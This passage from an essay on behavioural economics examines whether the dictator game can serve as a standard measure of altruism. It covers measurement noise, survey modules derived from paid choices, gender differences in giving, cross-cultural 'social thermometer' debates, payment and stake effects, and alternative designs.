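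Suppose the true correlation between people's lasting generosity in the game and their lasting helpfulness outside it is 0.5. A single dictator transfer has a reliability of 0.6, in line with the six-week figures.

A single act of helping is probably much less reliable. A generous person may walk past a charity collector because she is late, gave yesterday or, as Bartoš and Levely suggest, doesn't trust the charity. Haesevoets and colleagues asked 178 Belgian students about many kinds of helpful behaviour. Giving blood had a correlation of 0.25 with volunteering and 0.12 with donating money, and volunteering had a correlation of 0.17 with donating money. One kind of helping predicts another about as poorly as the games predict behaviour in the field. These figures suggest that a single act has a reliability of about 0.2 as a measure of general helpfulness.

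If the true correlation between giving in the game and helping outside it is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.6 for one transfer and 0.2 for one act of helping, the expected correlation between one transfer and one act is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or 0.17. Averaging several observations raises reliability because the noise partly cancels out. If one observation has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar observations has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The average of six transfers on different occasions would have a reliability of 0.9, and the average of ten acts of helping would have a reliability of 0.71.

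| Measure of giving in the game | Measure of helping | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| one transfer | one act | 0.17 |
| six transfers | one act | 0.21 |
| one transfer | ten acts | 0.33 |
| six transfers | ten acts | 0.40 |

In this example, a better measure of helping almost doubles the result, while a much better measure of giving in the game barely changes it. A researcher who compares one transfer in the game with one act of helping could easily blame the game for a weak result that is mostly due to the noise in a single act.

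Haesevoets and colleagues found some evidence from other games that noise can explain weak correlations between play and behaviour outside the game. Combining many kinds of helpful behaviour strengthened the correlations with a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. But a third game, in which players harvest from a common pool, predicted helpful behaviour poorly however many observations they combined, so noise can't explain every weak correlation.

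Noise doesn't fully explain the London results either. The five correlations with dictator transfers averaged about 0.01, and even the upper margin of error, about 0.13, is below the 0.17 in the example. Either the true correlation is well below 0.5, or a response to one unexpected request is an even noisier sign of helpfulness than I assumed.

Correcting for noise also doesn't help a researcher predict a particular decision, such as whether a given dictator will stop for the charity collector outside. The noise affects that decision too, so the relevant correlation is the uncorrected 0.17, even if the true correlation between the two tendencies is 0.5.

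## Should the game serve as a standard measure of altruism?

For the dictator game to serve as a standard measure of altruism, researchers would have to agree on what a transfer measures and how to run the game. They would also need grounds for treating a 30% transfer as equivalent in any experiment. Doctors in Lima and Oslo can compare their patients' temperatures because they agree on what temperature is and how to take it. Collecting more data reduces noise, but it doesn't make two experiments comparable if they measure different things.

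### The case for the game

The dictator game takes a few minutes, and researchers can explain it to people who can't read. It involves no strategy. Giving also costs money, which is why Whitt and Wilson used the game to study ethnic bias in postwar Bosnia. Jiménez-Buedo quotes their argument that people give up very little by answering an abstract question about how others should be treated.

No rival measure has such a long record, and a researcher who runs the game today can compare her results with hundreds of earlier ones. Walkowitz notes that many researchers add the game to studies of other topics just to measure each participant's generosity.

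The game is already close to a standard measure of altruism in development economics. Bartoš and Levely call it the game most closely associated with altruism, although they add that inequality aversion and norms may also affect transfers. Researchers now also use it to score language models for altruism by asking them to divide imaginary money, even though a model loses nothing by giving it away.

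### Survey questions chosen to match the game

The game has also shaped how researchers measure altruism without it. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) wanted a short questionnaire that would predict what people do when money is at stake. They recruited 409 University of Bonn students who had never taken part in an experiment. In two sessions a week apart, the students made paid choices that affected other people in one and answered survey questions about how they treat others in the other. The week between sessions made it harder for the students to match their answers to their choices.

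For each preference, Falk and colleagues started with about 30 questions, tried every combination, and selected those that best predicted the paid choices. The Global Preference Survey used questions chosen this way. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* reports that the preferences of 80,000 people in 76 countries varied more within countries than between them. According to Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, the survey had two questions about altruism: how much of a hypothetical sum people would donate, and how willing they were to give to good causes.

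The paid choice behind these questions was a dictator game in which 409 German students could share money with a charity. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues put the stakes at only €2.40. Falk and colleagues had tested their tasks on another 80 students, but without the altruism task, so they couldn't use that group to check the altruism questions. The worldwide measure of altruism is therefore based on the choices of the 409 students.

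Questions chosen for how well they predict transfers also share the flaws of transfers as a measure of altruism. Suppose that concern for the recipient and obedience to a sharing norm are unrelated, and that each accounts for half of the variation in transfers. A perfect measure of concern would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with transfers. A question that picked up both motives could correlate more strongly, so the researchers would choose it over the perfect measure of concern. They would most likely choose a hypothetical version of the game itself, because it has the game's flaws as well as its merits.

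Falk and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a paid choice was usually a hypothetical version of the same choice. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States for *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*. Hypothetical choices again predicted paid ones best in every country. Students' descriptions of themselves usually predicted paid choices too, but less well.

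Kosfeld and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that rise and fall together. Hypothetical choices fell into the same groups as paid choices, while self-descriptions formed their own groups. They conclude that the two kinds of measure capture different parts of a preference, and that researchers can't simply substitute one for the other. They couldn't say which was better. Paid choices were more closely related to differences between countries, such as levels of corruption, and survey answers to differences between individuals, such as whether they smoked. These comparisons covered several preferences besides altruism, and they included too few countries to establish much about countries in general.

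Self-descriptions seem to measure altruism better than they measure most other preferences. *The preference survey module* (Kosfeld and Sharafi, 2023), a smaller study of students in Tehran, found that altruism was the only social preference for which self-descriptions predicted paid choices.

### Are women more altruistic than men?

Researchers often compare how much two groups transfer in the game to learn whether one is more altruistic than the other. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) collected the original data from 53 studies with 15,016 people. On average, women gave 4 percentage points more of the endowment than men, but the difference was 2.3 points when the recipient was an anonymous person and 10.9 points when it was a charity.

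Some of this increase is unsurprising, because people give more to charities in general. Umer and colleagues found average giving of 21% to students and 45% to charities, so a gap that grew in proportion would rise from 2.3 points to about 5. The rest must come from something that affects women and men differently. The transfers don't show whether women respond more strongly to need, which many people would count as altruism, or just think better of the charities that researchers choose.

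The gap between women and men with an anonymous recipient is also too small for most experiments to detect. Bilén and colleagues calculate that the typical study of the standard game had only a 9% chance of finding it. Such a study can report a significant difference in the right direction only if its estimate is about 8 points or more, over three times the true gap of 2.3 points. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take roughly 1,800 women and 1,800 men.

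Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues responded to this problem with a much larger laboratory study of 675 women and 486 men at a Spanish university. On average, the women gave 35% of their €10 and the men gave 25%. About 92% of the women gave something, compared with 75% of the men. After adjusting for age, reasoning ability, personality, reported emotions and a few other factors, the researchers still found a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

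The adjusted figure isn't necessarily better. The women scored higher on agreeableness, and if agreeable people give because they care about others, adjusting for agreeableness removes part of the difference in altruism.

The margin of error on the unadjusted gap is less than 3 points, so chance can't explain why it is so much larger than 2.3, but the procedure might. Everyone in the Spanish study chose as a dictator and was also someone else's recipient, and a draw decided which role counted for their pay. Grech and colleagues have reported that changing who plays which role can even reverse the difference between women and men. The Spanish study was large enough to measure the gap precisely, but only for one version of the game and among students at one university.

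### A social thermometer

Comparing societies is even harder, and researchers doing so have made the most explicit argument that such games are measuring instruments. In 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported running ultimatum games with the Machiguenga, an indigenous people of the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers often offered as little as 20%, and responders almost never refused. In Los Angeles, proposers offered close to half. Henrich and other researchers then took the ultimatum, dictator and public goods games to 15 small-scale societies in South America, Africa and Asia.

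Guala argues in *Esperimenti paradigmatici* that this work turned the ultimatum game into a "social thermometer". To show that water boils at a lower temperature on a high plateau than at sea level, one needs a thermometer that works the same way in both places. Similarly, experimenters who keep the rules, payment and anonymity constant can attribute any difference in behaviour to the players or their society rather than to the experiment.

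On this view, researchers don't have to know what causes the difference. Scientists measured temperature long before they understood heat. They began with thermoscopes, which show only whether one thing is hotter than another, and judged them by whether their readings rose when people felt warmer. Scientists later added a scale using fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Guala adds that a thermometer measures a symptom rather than a cause, and that a diagnosis starts with a reading.

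He also accepts that the comparison is imperfect. People can check a thermometer against their own sense of hot and cold, but researchers have nothing comparable for the ultimatum game. Their own idea of fairness may be a poor guide to another society's.

A researcher who relied only on experimental games would have wrongly concluded that the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, were unusually selfish. Frank Marlowe found surprisingly little sharing among them in the games, although their society is deeply egalitarian. He argued that Hadza norms require people to share what others can see, such as large prey, but tolerate stinginess with things that are easy to hide, such as money.

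### Why Jiménez-Buedo rejects the comparison

Jiménez-Buedo uses the history of the thermometer to argue against treating the ultimatum and dictator games as measures. Early scientists had to connect an abstract quantity, temperature, to a procedure meant to measure it, which philosophers call the problem of coordination. They needed good thermometers to learn about temperature, but couldn't tell which thermometers were good without already knowing something about temperature.

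The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they escaped this circle by epistemic iteration. They started with a rough idea of temperature and a crude instrument, and repeatedly used each to correct the other. Jiménez-Buedo therefore does not object when researchers begin by defining generosity as whatever the dictator game measures, but she complains that they rarely go on to improve the definition.

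She points out that Engel pooled hundreds of treatments as measures of "generosity" without defining the term. Whitt and Wilson used transfers to measure ethnic bias. Haley and Fessler put stylised eyes on the dictator's screen to test whether a subtle cue would change behaviour. Their result didn't depend on whether transfers measure altruism, norm-following or something else. Camerer and Fehr wrote that dictator games "measure pure altruism", but also suggested using experimental games to measure moral authority and cultural homogeneity.

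Her other objection is that the same rules can mean different things to different people. Machiguenga responders who received low offers felt unlucky to have drawn the weaker role rather than insulted. If the ultimatum game measured sensitivity to norms, the Machiguenga would be less sensitive to norms than people in Los Angeles, a conclusion Jiménez-Buedo considers nonsensical. She thinks they were following different norms, and perhaps playing a different game. Henrich learned how they saw the game by living among them and interviewing them, and could not have learned it from the offers alone.

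She concludes that both games are useful for exploring behaviour and testing hypotheses, but that they don't measure altruism or any other well-defined quantity.

### Where the argument leaves the game

Part of this argument would also rule out ordinary measurements. An engineer who tests whether a new material keeps a pipe warm is measuring temperature, even though she isn't trying to improve the concept of temperature. A measure should be judged by whether anyone has connected its procedure to the concept, not by whether researchers in other fields use it for their own purposes.

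Some researchers have refined the dictator game as a measure of altruism. The crowding-out experiments separated altruism from warm glow, Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving, and Krupka and Weber measured norms separately from transfers. This looks a lot like epistemic iteration. But researchers who just want a quick measure of altruism mostly still use the original game, despite these improvements.

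Guala's weaker claim, that an instrument can be useful before anyone understands what it measures, is also hard to defend for altruism. Even a thermoscope has to put things in the right order, but the order of the two imaginary dictators, Anna and Ben, changed with the price of giving. A researcher who ranks people by their transfers needs a reason to prefer one price to the others, and the concept of altruism doesn't provide one.

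Neither objection rules out a more modest use of the game, which is to compare groups. If two groups play under the same rules and give different amounts, something about the groups differs, and the researcher can try to find out what. Guala and Jiménez-Buedo both accept this use, and both stress how much anthropologists' knowledge of each society added to the experimental results. They disagree mainly about whether to call such comparisons measurement.

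How much it matters if dictators' giving is an artefact of the experiment also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Jiménez-Buedo and Guala defended the game as a way to study how people interpret hints about what is appropriate, and Jiménez-Buedo still thinks it is useful for this.

### Are transfers comparable across experiments?

Engel calculated that 97% of the variance in his data lay between studies, which leaves very little for chance differences in who took part. This means that the average transfer depends heavily on the experiment. The figure doesn't cover differences between individuals, which are enormous within any one experiment. Many researchers had changed the game on purpose, so a high figure was to be expected, and it doesn't show that the plain game gives unstable results.

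A bigger worry is that researchers can explain only part of the differences. In Grech and colleagues' corrected version of Engel's data, the 24 features Engel recorded, together with who played which role, accounted for about 56% of the variation between treatments. The rest came from things nobody had recorded, possibly including the exact wording of the instructions.

Some known effects are larger than the differences researchers hope to find. Average transfers are about 12 percentage points lower in experiments with students than in otherwise similar experiments. That gap is three times the overall difference Bilén and colleagues found between women and men. Students may be less altruistic, or they may know more about experiments or feel less obliged to share with other students.

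It is also unclear whether people in poorer countries give more. Bartoš and Levely cite a meta-analysis by Cochard and colleagues in which dictators gave less in more developed countries. Grech and colleagues used regressions to adjust for other features of the experiments and found that transfers in developing countries were within about half a percentage point of those elsewhere. Bartoš and Levely warn that differences in method make such comparisons difficult.

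The size of the endowment may also matter. Jiménez-Buedo reports that dictators in Engel's collection gave a smaller share when more money was at stake. However, Larney, Rotella and Barclay note in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* that the results of earlier studies conflicted and that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect.

Whether real payment matters also depends on the stakes. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 people in Britain divide £1 online. A third would definitely be paid, a third had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and a third were told the money was hypothetical. The three groups gave similar amounts, averaging about 42%. More than 60% of people split the money equally, and only about 10% gave nothing, compared with 36% in Engel's collection.

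When Brañas-Garza and colleagues repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new people, those who were certain of payment were more selfish than before, while the other two groups behaved much the same. The researchers suspect that £1 is too little for people to treat as real money. If they are right, many low-stakes online experiments, including the $1 game in which Woodley and colleagues tested for demand effects, are closer to questionnaires than they appear.

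But participants may not realize that a hypothetical payment means they won't be paid. In a further experiment with 299 people, only about 30% of those who read that the payments were "hypothetical" understood that they would get no money. Among those asked to imagine the situation, only about 10% did. How much people gave was more closely related to whether they expected payment than to which instructions they had read. So a study that finds no difference between real and hypothetical money may do so because many participants in the hypothetical condition expected real money.

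Paying only some participants is a common compromise. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Umer, which suggests that students in laboratories behave much the same on average whether all or only some of them are paid. In an experiment in Cologne with €10 at stake, Walkowitz compared six versions of the game by how well transfers agreed with three other measures of generosity, including a donation to charity.

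In Walkowitz's comparison of six procedures, the standard version of the game agreed best with the other measures. Paying for one of two decisions, or having fewer recipients than dictators, worked about as well. When he paid only half of the pairs, the average transfer didn't change significantly, but transfers no longer agreed well enough with the other measures. If this is right, a researcher who checks only the average could miss the problem. But each version had 32 dictators, and with groups that small, two correlations have to differ by about 0.5 before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. His results are a reason to be careful about payment, but they aren't precise enough to rank the six procedures.

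### What could replace it?

Researchers who are dissatisfied with the standard game have several alternatives. Each one corrects a particular weakness, at a price.

| Alternative | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several prices of giving | Shows how a dictator responds when giving becomes cheaper or dearer | At least eight decisions per person, and participants who can follow them |
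| A charity as recipient | Gives altruists a clear reason to give | Opinions about the charity affect the gift |
| Options to give or take | Separates people who would take from people who would only keep | Respect for other people's property affects the result |
| Survey questions | Cheap, and can cover many situations | Nothing is at stake, and people may flatter themselves |
| Several different tasks | Averages out what is peculiar to one task | Takes longer, and the tasks may share the same flaws |

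Price-varying budgets answer the objection about Anna and Ben, but they still can't distinguish concern for the recipient from a rule about equal shares. They are also hard to use with people who have little schooling or time.

Charities are hard to standardise. If one laboratory uses a cancer charity and another uses a local animal shelter, their results aren't comparable, and no single charity means the same thing to people everywhere.

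Researchers would learn more about the large group of dictators who give nothing if dictators could take as well as give. The rules would still influence the results, because a choice between giving $5 and taking $5 is as arbitrary as a choice between giving $10 and giving nothing. Two laboratories would still have to agree on how much money each player starts with.

Survey answers can also be hard to compare between people. Kosfeld and colleagues mention reference bias, in which people judge themselves by the standards of those around them. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity may call herself average if all her friends do the same, while someone who gives less may call himself very willing to give because his friends give little. Falk and colleagues also acknowledge in their published summary that hypothetical questions introduce errors.

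Using several tasks reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the influence of windfall money and anonymous partners if every task involves them. A good set of measures would combine paid choices with reports from friends and records of actual helping, which would make it expensive.

The best measure depends on what the researcher means by altruism. If altruism means giving something up for someone else, the standard game records one instance of it, and a set of varied tasks would record more. If it means a preference for the recipient to have more, the researcher should vary both the price of giving and what the recipient already has. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues varied what the recipient already has. If it means a motive whose final aim is another person's welfare, none of the alternatives in the table measures it, because different motives can lead to the same choices and answers.

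It would therefore be a mistake to adopt the standard game as the measure of altruism, but laboratories could still agree on a standard way to run it. Kosfeld and colleagues show how much work this takes. They used the same instructions in every country, had the translations checked by translating them back, and set the stakes by the local price of a comparable food item. These steps removed several reasons why answers from students in Tehran and Bogotá might differ, though they couldn't guarantee that the students understood the choice in the same way. A laboratory could run the agreed version alongside its preferred measure. If the preferred measure then gave an unusual result, the laboratory could see whether this came from the measure or from participants who also gave unusual amounts in the agreed version.
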